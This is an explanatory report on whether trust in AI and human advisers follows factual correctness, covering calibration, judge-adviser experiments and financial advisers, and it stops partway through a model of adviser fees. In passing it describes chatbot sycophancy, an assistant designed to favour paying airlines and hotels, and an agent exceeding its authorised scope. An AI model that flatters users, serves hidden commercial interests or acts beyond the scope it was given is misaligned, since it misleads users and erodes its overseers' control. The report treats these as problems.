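# Does Trust in AI Advisers Follow Factual Correctness, and What Else Do People Value in an Adviser?

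## What the argument says, and what trust and correctness mean

Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists who study trust in AI advisers examine when people depend on the answers and recommendations of AI systems, and when they should. Most of the concepts they use come from older work on trust between people, such as employees and managers, laypeople and experts, and patients and doctors. An adviser is any person or AI system whose answer or recommendation someone else may use in making a decision, but the person advised is the one who decides.

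This report examines the claim that the person we trust most is usually not the person who is right most often, and that the same may be true of AI systems. Factual correctness is the share of an adviser's checkable answers that are true. It is the obvious measure for ranking advisers, and AI developers use much the same measure when they test their models against an answer key and publish the scores. The argument for taking this claim seriously has four premises and a conclusion.

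1. Many questions on which people want advice have no answer key. Nobody can mark "should I take the job in another city?" right or wrong, and often not even years afterwards.
2. Where somebody can mark the answers, errors differ in cost. A wrong film date and a wrong drug dose each take one point off a score.
3. No adviser is always right, so the person advised must know when to rely on the advice and when to work the question out alone.
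4. When the person cannot check the advice, the adviser's motive matters, because an ill-disposed adviser can do harm where nobody will look.
5. A count of right answers therefore does not settle whom to trust.

Someone can accept the conclusion and still think correctness is the most important thing about an adviser. The premises differ in importance and in what supports them. The lack of an answer key limits what a score can measure, especially when people use an AI system as a thought partner, to help them reason, plan or decide rather than to supply a finished answer. It is a smaller difficulty that some errors do more harm than others, since a scorer who knows how much harm each error does can weight them accordingly. The premise about when to rely on advice is largely arithmetic, and the one about motive depends on what trust is.

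The remark about whom we trust most combines two claims. The descriptive claim is that the trust people give does not follow correctness. Experiments and surveys can support or refute it. The normative claim is that the trust an adviser deserves depends on more than correctness. No survey can establish this, because people may be trusting the wrong advisers. If people preferred a flattering chatbot to an accurate one, the descriptive claim would be true, but this would not support the normative claim. If people rewarded only accuracy, the normative claim could still be true, because they might be overlooking something they ought to care about. The four premises support only the normative claim.

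The business journalist Shane Snow makes the descriptive claim about chatbots in *The Intellectually Dishonest Habit AI Inherited from Humans*. Snow imagines an employee who makes things up 10% of the time. An employer might keep the employee if they meant well, but anyone would throw out a calculator with that error rate. Snow thinks a chatbot is like the calculator, but people treat it like the employee because its friendly tone persuades them that it does not mean to be wrong. Snow also blames sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, and thinks the resulting trust is a mistake. The essay gives no source for the 10%. Snow offers the popularity of chatbots as the puzzle to explain, but popularity does not show that people trust them, since people also use many things that they check.

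### Trust, reliance and good will

Trust is a person's willingness to depend on an adviser whose failure could harm them. It is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice. Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that make an adviser deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it.

This notion of trust comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, based on the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control the party. Taking the risk is a separate step. The paper also distinguishes trust from predictability. For example, a boss who always "shoots the messenger" is entirely predictable, and employees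 withhold bad news for that reason.

In research on AI, people's stated trust and their behaviour differ often enough to make the distinction worth keeping. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, review work in which people report trusting an AI system and then do not use it. They also cite a cross-cultural preprint on moral advice with the opposite pattern, in which participants said they trusted AI advisers less than human ones but revised their judgements to a similar degree after advice from either. A finding that people "do not trust AI" can therefore depend on whether the researchers measured what people said or what they did.

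People can also rely on someone without trusting them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier treats trust as reliance on another's good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he would have disappointed them but not betrayed them, because they had relied on his routine and not on his good will. Baier also described trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of good will. In *Response to Olli Lagerspetz* (1997), she called this description a first approximation and stressed that people can trust without choosing to or imagining a betrayal.

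On a strict reading of Baier's account, people cannot trust AI, because a system without a will has no good will to rely on. Some philosophers accept this and hold that people who say they trust a machine merely rely on it. Everett and colleagues answer that what people feel is a separate question. In another preprint they cite, participants found it natural to say "I trust the AI" and unnatural to say "I trust the moon". That is enough for the descriptive claim, which is about the attitude people actually have.

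The normative claim needs a substitute for the good will that trust between people relies on. Boyd (2024), in *Can We Trust AI Chatbots?*, suggests that the absence of motives might be enough, since a person who thinks everyone around them is trying to mislead them may turn to a source with no intentions. Boyd acknowledges that a chatbot can be no more neutral than the material it draws on. Another weakness is that the companies that build chatbots have motives.

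### Grounds for trusting an adviser

Mayer and colleagues surveyed earlier explanations of why one adviser seems more trustworthy than another, some with as many as ten factors, and reduced them to ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within some domain. Benevolence is good will towards the person advised, apart from any profit to the adviser. Integrity is adherence to principles that the person advised finds acceptable.

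Their example is a junior employee with a possible mentor. Suppose the mentor knows the business thoroughly and is known for honesty, but feels no attachment to the employee. It would be unwise for the employee to confess a mistake, since the mentor might use the information to help the company in a way that harms the employee. A kind mentor without ability is no safer, because someone who doesn't know what to say to whom can ruin a career despite good intentions. So lacking any one of the three can undermine trust.

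Factual correctness is only one part of ability in this scheme. An adviser's openness about doubt is harder to place because it requires both the skill to tell an unreliable answer from a reliable one and the integrity to say when an answer is unreliable.

The model concerns ability, benevolence and integrity as the truster perceives them, and those perceptions can be wrong. The article also proposes the model only for two people in an organisation, and does not test it. The model does give a reason to expect trust to differ from correctness, because it adds to these three grounds a general propensity to trust, which varies from person to person and has nothing to do with the adviser. Even so, Everett and colleagues report that an AI system's perceived performance is a key predictor of trust in it, and that trust drops quickly once people see an algorithm fail, especially at something they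 consider easy.

*Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) applies the scheme to AI and uses it to explain when trust is justified, rather than why people trust. For trust to be justified, an assistant must be competent, meaning able to do what it is supposed to do, and aligned, meaning that it fits the user's values and interests. Alignment here covers both benevolence and integrity. The same conditions apply to the developer, who needs the competence to build such an assistant and the motives and commitments to build one that serves its users.

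Including developers lets the account of trust cover good will, which it would otherwise leave out. Manzini and colleagues describe a user who thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit the user's tastes. The assistant is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access, so it has not malfunctioned, and a test of its general knowledge would not reveal the arrangement. Manzini and colleagues all worked at Google or Google DeepMind, which develop AI assistants, so they were writing partly about their own employers' incentives.

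Manzini and colleagues also describe a substitute for trust, which they call confidence. A patient may know nothing about the motives of the people who run a hospital and still depend on it, because licences, professional rules and laws govern what happens there. Confidence in this sense is unrelated to how sure an adviser sounds. Manzini and colleagues think people should look for such assurances instead of guessing at motives when an adviser's interests may conflict with the user's.

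People who cannot check an answer usually cannot check the adviser's competence directly either. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records. Arguments are hard for a novice to weigh because a quick, smooth reply may come from mastery of the subject or only from practice in debating.

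Interests are easier to find out about. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by pharmaceutical companies. Companies may have chosen better drugs to study, so bias may not explain the whole gap. Still, a novice can learn something useful from who funded a study without understanding the pharmacology.

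Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. They depend on feedback, which means learning what the right answer was after following or rejecting advice. His example is a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. When he wrote, only an expert could say whether there would be one, but on the day anyone there will be able to see for themselves. A forecaster who is repeatedly right about such things earns trust on grounds that a novice can verify. Much advice is never tested this way, since someone who turns down a job in another city, for example, does not find out how it would have gone.

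### Calibration, discrimination and the weight of advice

A track record of right and wrong answers leaves out how sure the adviser claimed to be. Calibration measures how closely stated confidence matches the share of correct answers. For example, when a well-calibrated adviser gives answers with 80% confidence, 80% of them are right. Calibration alone is of limited use, because an adviser who is right 85% of the time can be perfectly calibrated by saying "85% sure" about every answer, and the person advised still can't tell which 15 answers in a hundred to doubt.

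That requires discrimination, which is how well an adviser's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. An adviser can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. For example, an adviser might claim 99% confidence in answers that are right 90% of the time, and 90% confidence in answers that are right half the time. Both claims are too high, but someone with enough feedback could learn to discount them.

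Goldman argues that a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. A disciple who repeats whatever the guru says therefore adds none. Similarly, if an adviser is as likely to sound certain when wrong as when right, that certainty doesn't help a listener judge whether an answer is correct.

Researchers also need a measure of how far people act on what they hear. When the advice is a number, a common one is the weight of advice, the distance a person moves from a first estimate towards the adviser's, as a fraction of the whole distance between them:

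weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone first estimates 100, hears the adviser say 150, and settles on 120. The person has moved 20 out of a possible 50, so the weight of advice is 0.4. A value of 0 means the person ignored the adviser, and a value of 1 means the person adopted the advice outright. The weight of advice measures reliance but not the reasons for it, and a high value is not a good result if the advice was bad.

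### Two advisers

A small example shows how much the choice of adviser can depend on signals of doubt. A user faces 100 questions. A right final answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1. Working alone, the user is right 90% of the time, but the effort takes 0.2 off the score for each question. Adviser X is right on 85% of the questions and never signals doubt. Adviser Y flags 40 of its answers as doubtful and is right on 55% of them. It is right on 97% of the other 60. Y therefore has 22 + 58.2 = 80.2 right answers, almost five fewer than X, so X ranks higher on correctness.

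| What the user does | Right | Wrong | Effort cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone on every question | 90 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Accepts everything from X | 85 | 15 | 0 | 70 |
| Accepts everything from Y | 80.2 | 19.8 | 0 | 60.4 |
| Accepts Y's sure answers, solves the flagged ones | 94.2 | 5.8 | 8 | 80.4 |

The user scores 10.4 points higher with Y, the less accurate adviser, than with X. For the user to score the same 80.4 points with X, which doesn't flag doubt, X would have to be right 90.2% of the time. But a user who ignores Y's flags and accepts everything it says scores lower than a user of X, and only slightly higher than someone with no adviser.

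Accepting an answer that has a chance *p* of being right brings, on average, *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. Solving the question alone brings 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.6. Accepting is at least as good when 2*p* − 1 ≥ 0.6, that is, when *p* is at least 0.8. The user should therefore accept Y's sure answers, at 0.97, but not its flagged ones, at 0.55. X's answers, at 0.85, also meet the threshold, so the user should accept all of them, even though some will be wrong. Snow's chatbot, right nine times in ten, would meet it too, so a user in this position has a sound reason to keep using it, whether or not they believe it has good intentions.

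Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out the general case. Let *a* be the person's chance of being right alone, *λ* the cost of the effort and *β* the penalty for a wrong decision. A rational person who takes the system's confidence at face value accepts its answer when

confidence ≥ *a* − *λ* / (1 + *β*)

With 0.9, 0.2 and 1, the formula gives a threshold of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, as before. If a wrong answer loses 3 points instead of 1, the threshold rises to 0.85, and X's advice is worth no more than the user's own work, since both earn 40 points. Y's advice still earns 68.8 points if the user heeds the flags.

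Bansal and colleagues reasoned that developers should train AI systems differently. The usual method rewards a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, for accuracy on all cases equally, although accuracy on cases the person will solve anyway doesn't help the pair. They therefore retrained classifiers to maximise the expected utility of person and system together, using two artificial datasets and four real ones covering credit, reoffending and deaths in hospital. The retrained classifiers mostly lost some accuracy on doubtful cases and made more high-confidence predictions. On the hospital data, the simpler of their two types of model lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, while expected utility rose from 0.694 to 0.760.

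The practical result is weaker than the formal one. Expected utility gives credit according to the classifier's confidence in the true answer. When Bansal and colleagues counted actual right and wrong decisions instead, the score on the hospital data fell from 0.8 to 0.765. It fell on all four real datasets with both types of model, and rose only on artificial data. The study also had no human participants. Its calculations assume a person who always believes the stated confidence and always obeys the rule, and whether real people do so is a question for experiments on human confidence. The work establishes that the more accurate adviser can be the worse partner, but not that this way of training produces a better one.

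On one of the credit datasets, the most accurate of the simpler models was right 73% of the time, but the person and model together had an expected utility of 0.487, compared with 0.5 for the person alone. The model's advice lowered expected utility even under a rule meant to use advice rationally, which can happen when a system is confident and wrong.

### The case for correctness

A defender of correctness can accept this arithmetic. All else equal, an adviser who is right more often is better, and X would have been the better choice if it had flagged its doubtful answers as well as Y does. Calibration and discrimination also concern truth, because both compare what an adviser claims with what is true. On this view, the example shows that a single percentage is a poor summary of how an adviser's claims relate to the truth, but it gives no reason to value anything other than truth.

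Goldman's account of expertise supports the defender. He defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to reach true answers to new questions in it. He treats an expert's interests as evidence about correctness too, because they make the expert's statements less likely to be accurate. The LessWrong post *Evaluating expertise* says more bluntly that we ultimately want to know an expert's past predictive accuracy, but that the records are sometimes incomplete or do not exist yet.

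The objection is right about calibration and discrimination, which refine the idea of correctness rather than compete with it. The argument's stated conclusion still holds, because even someone who cares only about truth cannot choose between X and Y just by counting right answers. But the stronger thesis, that trustworthiness includes something besides truth, needs a different argument.

The fact that some errors matter more than others is a partial objection, because how much a mistake matters depends on the life of the person advised, not on the adviser's accuracy. The paid-for holiday is a stronger objection. Every statement the assistant makes may be true: the flight exists, the price is correct, and the hotel has a pool. A defender can fairly reply that the assistant implied something false, that this was the best trip for the user. But this reply requires marking a judgement about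 the user's interests as right or wrong, and there is no answer key to mark it against.

Baier describes a case in which trustworthiness cannot be explained in terms of truth. A babysitter decides that the nursery would look better purple and starts painting. He means well and may be right about the colour, but he is untrustworthy as a babysitter because the parents left him in charge only of the child. An agent, meaning an AI system that takes actions with tools over many steps on a user's behalf, can fail in the same way. It may exceed its authorised scope, the actions and resources it has permission to use for the task, even if every judgement it makes is correct.

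## Human advisers in laboratory experiments

In everyday life, confident advisers are often more accurate too, so when people follow one, it is hard to tell whether they are responding to the confidence or the accuracy. To separate the two, psychologists invent advisers and write their advice. They can then make one adviser confident but wrong and another hesitant but right, and see whom people follow.

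The usual set-up is the judge-adviser experiment, in which the "judge" is the participant who has to decide. One round goes like this:

1. The participant answers a question alone, such as how much the person in a photograph weighs.
2. The participant sees the adviser's answer, sometimes with a statement of how sure the adviser is.
3. The participant gives a final answer, which may be the first one again.
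4. In some experiments the participant then learns whether the adviser was right. In others the next question follows at once.

Participants answer once before receiving advice and again afterward, so that researchers can distinguish those who took the advice from those who already agreed with it. They measure reliance by the shift from the first answer to the final one, often expressed as the weight of advice, and measure trust with a questionnaire.

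### Track record

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, ran three studies of how much weight people give to advice and a fourth of how much they will pay for it. People gave advice less weight than their own opinion. *Seeking advice*, a later paper on how people sample opinions, calls this the most consistent finding in the field and adds that people would usually do better to average the two estimates. Averaging works because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the truth is 130, a first estimate of 100 is off by 30 and an adviser's estimate of 150 is off by 20, but their average, 125, is off by only 5.

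Yaniv and Kleinberger also found that an adviser's reputation forms quickly and is easier to lose than to gain. Trust therefore depended on the adviser's track record, but errors counted for more than successes. This asymmetry may be reasonable. Suppose an adviser is either very good, and right 95% of the time, or mediocre, and right 60% of the time. A right answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is very good by about 1.6 (0.95 / 0.60), while a wrong answer multiplies the odds that the adviser is mediocre by 8 (0.40 / 0.05). Someone reasoning well about such an adviser would also let one error undo several successes.

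### Confidence and errors

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who estimated the chance that each of several stocks would rise. According to Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, the advisers always agreed on whether a stock would rise or fall, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points, giving a stock an 80% chance of rising when the other gave it 65%. Participants saw what each stock did, and both advisers were right on 18 of the 24 trials.

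In all three of Price and Stone's experiments, participants tended to prefer the overconfident adviser, who they thought knew more. In the third experiment, the two advisers had made the same number of correct forecasts, but their confidence affected how many correct forecasts participants attributed to each. Price and Stone use the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that greater confidence is a sign of greater knowledge.

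The students' preference for the overconfident adviser is more reasonable than it looks. On each of the 18 correct trials, that adviser's forecast was closer to the outcome, so anyone comparing the two advisers stock by stock would have seen the overconfident one win three times out of four. But it did worse on the other six trials. Suppose, for simplicity, that the moderate adviser always said 75% and the overconfident one 90%, and that each forecast loses the square of its distance from the outcome. Over 24 trials, the moderate adviser loses 4.5 points and the overconfident one 5.04, so the moderate adviser is better overall despite losing most of the comparisons. Few people would keep such a score in their heads, and Sah and colleagues note that the students apparently had no financial incentive to be accurate.

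Confidence can also make an adviser less credible when the adviser has made an error. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, tested this with witnesses in invented court cases. As Jarrett (2007) recounts in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, 48 students each read one of four versions of a transcript. The key witness was either absolutely sure or openly uncertain, and in half the versions was wrong about the time of a theft by an hour and a half. Readers found the sure witness more credible when there was no error, but the uncertain witness more credible when there was one. They were as likely to give a guilty verdict when the prosecution witness had erred but admitted uncertainty as when the witness was sure and had made no error.

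The first experiment was small, with 48 readers divided among four versions, but a second experiment with 103 people had the same result. In the second, two witnesses contradicted each other about a car accident, and participants at first believed the confident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible. The number of errors cannot explain this change, since both witnesses had made a mistake.

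Tenney, Spellman and MacCoun (2008), in *The Benefits of Knowing What You Know*, concluded from two further experiments that witnesses' credibility depends on whether their beliefs were justified, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explains it. They call this calibration, meaning that witnesses are confident when right and unconfident when wrong, so their term also covers discrimination. The ability to notice calibration seems to develop with age. In the four experiments of *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited informants whose confidence did not match their accuracy, but children of five and six did not.

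### Whether people check

Sah and colleagues asked why Price and Stone's participants had rewarded overconfidence while Tenney's had punished it. They suspected that it depended on how easily people could check whether the adviser was right.

Participants estimated people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs by assigning probabilities to 14 ten-pound intervals. An adviser then named one interval and said how confident they were in it. The experimenters told participants that the adviser had seen a full-body picture, so everyone had a good reason to listen at the start. More accurate answers earned more tickets in a lottery for $100 prizes.

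In the first study, each of 184 participants had one of four advisers. The adviser's confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and the adviser was either right or wrong on all of the first five photographs. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. On the last five, every adviser was right, but participants saw neither the adviser's confidence nor the true weight. They then rated the adviser on six statements, such as "I trusted my advisor", and Sah and colleagues averaged the ratings into a credibility score.

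The confident, accurate adviser scored highest, at 4.00, followed by the hesitant, accurate one at 3.67. Among inaccurate advisers, the hesitant one scored higher than the confident one, at 2.84 against 2.23. Reliance, measured as the average weight of advice, was 0.84 for accurate advisers and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and confidence made no reliable difference to it. A weight of 0.54 seems high for an adviser who had been wrong five times in a row. This may be partly because Sah and colleagues measured the size of each shift but not its direction, so a participant who moved away from the advice also counted as persuaded.

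In the second study, 377 people each judged five photographs. Some learned after every photograph whether the adviser had been right, some never did, and some could buy this information for one lottery ticket per photograph. The weights of advice were as follows.

| Feedback on the adviser | Accurate | Inaccurate | Confident | Hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
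| For sale | no reliable difference | no reliable difference | 0.77 | 0.54 |

When feedback was free, participants responded to the advisers' accuracy, and the difference between confident and hesitant advisers was no larger than chance could explain. Without feedback, they could not tell good advice from bad and followed the confident adviser almost completely. This was understandable, since the advisers' confidence was their only clue besides their own impression of the photograph.

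Only 44% of the participants who could buy feedback ever did. Feedback cost one ticket, half the most that anyone could win on a photograph, so refusing may have been sensible. But the price was the same whichever adviser a participant had, and 53% of those with a hesitant adviser bought feedback at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident one. Participants were therefore less likely to check the confident adviser, whom they relied on more, so an adviser who sounds sure can avoid a check that would reveal unjustified confidence.

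Participants' stated trust also did not match their reliance on advice. When they could buy feedback, their credibility ratings followed accuracy (3.35 for accurate advisers and 3.06 for inaccurate ones) and did not reliably follow confidence, while the weight they gave to advice followed confidence and did not reliably follow accuracy. When no feedback was available, they rated the confident adviser only slightly more credible than the hesitant one (3.54 against 3.20) but relied on the confident adviser much more, so the questionnaires alone would have made them seem fairly cautious.

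### Admitting uncertainty

Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, argue that how confidently advisers speak is different from how certain they claim the outcome is, so these findings do not mean that advisers should always hide doubt when nobody can check. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people forecast an uncertain event with the help of advice and then rated the advice or chose between two advisers. Advisers who said they were "not sure" did worse than confident ones, as earlier work would predict. But participants did not mark advisers down for giving a range of outcomes or a numerical probability, or for saying that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between an adviser who gave uncertain advice and one who gave certain advice, they more often chose the uncertain one.

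People may like advice without following it, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice That Is Accompanied...*, measured reliance in 12 more studies with 17,615 people. In some of these, participants predicted the total points in an American football game and then saw a best guess, such as 45. Half of them also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether their own forecast or the adviser's would determine their bonus. Adding an interval like this made people more likely to follow the advice in 11 of the 12 studies, although not every difference was statistically significant. One possible reason is that people whose own guess falls outside the interval realize that their guess is probably unreasonable.

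In ten of the studies, participants believed that the forecast came from a statistical model, so most of this evidence is not about human advisers. The effect of adding an interval did not depend on the quality of the advice or on whether participants knew the adviser's past performance. A poor adviser can apparently gain from adding one about as much as a good adviser can, so the result is not evidence that people were detecting accuracy.

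The confidence heuristic can persist even when advisers give numerical probabilities. Both of Price and Stone's advisers did so, and participants still preferred the one with the more extreme numbers. Part of the explanation may be that people differ in how they judge confidence. According to *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, people who think reflectively regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers in that research could also seem more expert by lowering their average confidence while varying it more from one prediction to the next. This is close to rewarding an adviser who flags doubtful answers, but the variation only helps the person being advised if the adviser is less confident about the answers that are wrong.

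### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

People who get no feedback still know how often an adviser agrees with them. Suppose a person answers two-choice questions and is right a fraction *a* of the time, and the adviser is right a fraction *b* of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

chance of agreement = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

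Someone who is right 70% of the time will agree with an adviser who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with an adviser who is right 60% of the time on 54%. The better adviser agrees more often, so trusting whoever agrees more leads to the right choice. In general, the gap between two advisers' rates of agreement is (2*a* − 1) times the gap between their accuracies, where *a* is the person's own accuracy. Here that is 0.4 × 20, or 8 percentage points. If the person is right only half the time, the gap disappears and agreement doesn't show which adviser is more accurate. If the person is right 30% of the time, the worse adviser agrees more often.

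The formula also implies that people have reason to give agreement more weight when they feel sure, provided they are right more often at those times. The gap between the same two advisers is 18 points on questions where the person is right 95% of the time, but only 2 points where the person is right 55% of the time.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested whether people use this strategy, which they call agreement-in-confidence. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which held more. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time. An adviser, shown as a photograph with a recorded voice, then agreed or disagreed, and participants revised their answer and their confidence. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was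 wrong, and the rest got no feedback on individual answers. Pescetelli and Yeung measured an adviser's influence by how far the participant's confidence shifted.

In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisers were right 80% or 60% of the time and made their mistakes independently of the participants. Accurate advisers had more influence than inaccurate ones, even among participants who got no feedback, so people can learn something about an adviser's accuracy without being told the correct answers. Advisers who were always right when they said "I'm sure" also had more influence than advisers whose confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. In the group without feedback, competence ratings differed in the same directions, but the group had only 23 people and neither difference quite reached significance.

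The method fails when adviser and listener tend to make the same mistakes, for example because they read the same news or share a bias. An experiment with another 46 people varied agreement and accuracy separately. One adviser was right only 60% of the time but agreed with the participant on 80% of trials, and endorsed about five in six of the participant's mistakes. Another was right 80% of the time but agreed on only 60% of trials, and contradicted about five in six of the mistakes. The second adviser was more useful, but without feedback, participants' competence ratings rose with agreement and showed no effect of accuracy. Both agreement and accuracy increased an adviser's influence, but agreement had the larger effect. With feedback, accuracy mattered more than agreement, though participants still gave agreeing advisers some extra credit.

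A third experiment, with 50 participants, used advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often, but at different times. When participants had chosen correctly, one adviser was more likely to agree if they had felt sure, and another if they had felt unsure. Without feedback, the adviser who backed sure answers had the most influence and the highest ratings, although only the lead over a third, neutral adviser was statistically reliable. With feedback, the order reversed, and participants rated the adviser who backed unsure answers as more competent than the one who backed sure answers. Since the advisers were equally accurate, these participants were valuing help where they needed it, which a count of right answers doesn't measure.

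*Psychology of advisor choice*, a thesis chapter that partially replicated Pescetelli and Yeung's findings, points out that the results without feedback may simply reflect a preference for agreement when it doesn't make people less accurate. Pescetelli and Yeung did find that advisers who usually agreed with participants had more influence even when they disagreed, so participants had formed a lasting attitude to each adviser and were not just dismissing unwelcome answers one at a time. But that attitude could as easily be liking as a belief that the adviser was accurate.

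Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated groups of people who judge one another by whether they agree. Trust tracked accuracy as long as the members' judgements were independent. When some members shared a bias and nobody got feedback, those with the same bias came to trust each other and distrust the rest.

### Skilled performers as advisers

In the experiments described so far, the adviser and the participant answer the same question. Much advice is about how to do something, and people tend to seek it from someone who does that thing well. *Tips From the Top* (Levari, Gilbert and Wilson, 2022) tested this tendency in studies with 8,693 adults. Experimenters can't mark a tip as true or false, but they can measure whether the people who receive it improve.

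*Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the main studies. More than 1,100 people played Word Scramble, making as many words as possible from a board of letters in 60 seconds, and then said whose advice they would want. They strongly preferred the best players. Next, 100 people played six rounds and wrote advice for future players, and the best players among them thought their advice was the best. Another 2,085 people played one round, received either no advice or advice from a randomly chosen adviser, and played five more. Players did better after getting advice, but the best performers' advice helped no more than the others'. A study with darts had a similar result.

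The people who got the top performers' advice nevertheless thought it had helped them more. The experimenters had not told them who wrote it, so something in the text must have impressed them. Two assistants who did not know the hypotheses coded the advice for seven properties, including how authoritative, articulate and actionable it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, and it did not correlate with how much the advice helped. Sounding authoritative was not a consistent predictor, which is evidence that confidence does not explain every case of misplaced trust.

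Levari and colleagues suggest that experts may leave out basics they no longer think about, explain poorly, or offer more tips than anyone can use. The last possibility points to a limit of the experiments, since, as The Psychologist notes, players with more time to absorb a long list of good suggestions might eventually have gained from it. Levari and colleagues do not claim that performance is never a useful guide to the quality of advice.

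### Where trust followed accuracy

The descriptive claim is best supported in experiments where people could not check the advice. Without feedback, Sah's participants followed accurate and inaccurate advisers equally, and Pescetelli and Yeung's participants rated an adviser who shared their mistakes above one who would have corrected them. Levari's players could see their own scores but had nothing to compare them with, and they misjudged which advice had helped. When feedback was free and clear, trust and reliance mostly followed accuracy, and people punished overconfidence.

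Feedback does not fully explain whether people favour accurate advisers. Price and Stone's students saw the outcomes and still preferred the overconfident adviser, while Pescetelli and Yeung's first group without feedback picked out the accurate advisers. People seem to need evidence they can use, and a list of 24 stock forecasts may offer less of it than their own judgement of which box held more dots.

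These results do not establish the stronger claim that the person we trust most is usually not the one who is right most often. The experimenters deliberately separated confidence and agreement from accuracy to learn which cues people use. How often those cues mislead people outside the laboratory depends on how closely they correlate with accuracy there. In the research that Sah and colleagues review, the relationship between confidence and accuracy ranges from clear to nonexistent. The advisers in these experiments also had nothing to gain if people followed their advice, whereas real advisers often do. Sah and colleagues expect that knowing what an adviser is paid for would change how much people trust the advice.

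## Financial advisers and doctors

Financial advisers and doctors give advice for a living, and the people they advise can seldom tell whether a particular recommendation was right. A sensible investment can lose money, and a patient who recovers might have recovered without the treatment.

Researchers can compare many financial portfolios with the market, which a single client cannot do, and they find that professionals do worse than the market on average. In *Money Doctors*, Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny (2015) cite an estimate that mutual funds, after fees, return about 0.67 percentage points a year less than passive strategies such as index funds, which hold the whole market. Some studies put the shortfall at 2% when all the fees that clients pay are included. Clients who wanted only returns would buy an index fund instead. Gennaioli and colleagues suggest that clients also pay for reassurance,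 and note that nearly all registered investment advisers advertise trust, experience and dependability instead of past performance.

### Paying for reassurance

In their model, an investor divides one unit of wealth between a safe asset, such as a bank account, and a risky one, such as shares. The risky asset earns *R* more than the safe one on average, and its return has variance *σ*. The investor likes a high expected outcome and dislikes variance:

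utility = E(*c*) − (*a*/2) Var(*c*)

Here *c* is what the investor has to spend at the end, and *a* is how strongly the investor dislikes risk when the most trusted manager handles the money. In standard models this dislike depends only on the investor, but here it also depends on who manages the money. It is infinite for an investor acting alone, who therefore keeps the money in the bank. With a second manager it is *a*/*τ*, where *τ* lies between 0 and 1 and is lower the less the investor trusts that manager relative to the first. The two managers are otherwise identical. The fees then follow in four steps.

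1. An investor who puts a share *x* of their wealth into the risky asset, through a manager who charges a fee *f* per unit invested, has an expected utility equal to the safe return plus *x*(*R* − *f*) − (*a*/2)*x*²*σ*.
2. The investor raises *x* until a little more risk costs as much as it earns, which happens at *x* = (*R* − *f*)/(*aσ*). Halving the felt cost of risk doubles the investment.
3. At that point the gain over leaving everything in the bank is (*R* − *f*)²/(2*aσ*). The investor picks the manager with whom this gain is larger, so enough extra trust can make up for a higher fee.
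4. Each manager sets a fee with this in mind. Gennaioli and colleagues spread *τ* evenly between 1 − *θ* and 1, so that *θ* measures how unequally investors trust the two managers. In proportional terms, a small rise in the fee gains the manager 1/*f*. It loses 1/(*R* − *f*) because clients invest less, and 2/(*θ*(*R* − *f*)) because some of them leave. Gains and losses balance when

*f* = *θ*/(1 + *θ*) × *R*/2

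Suppose *R* is 6%, *σ* is 0.04, *a* is 2.5 and *θ* is 0.5. The fee is then 1%. The client puts half their wealth into shares and, after the fee, expects to earn 2.5% of their total wealth more than if they had kept it all in the bank. The manager has no special skill, so the invested money earns 1 percentage point less than the market after the fee.

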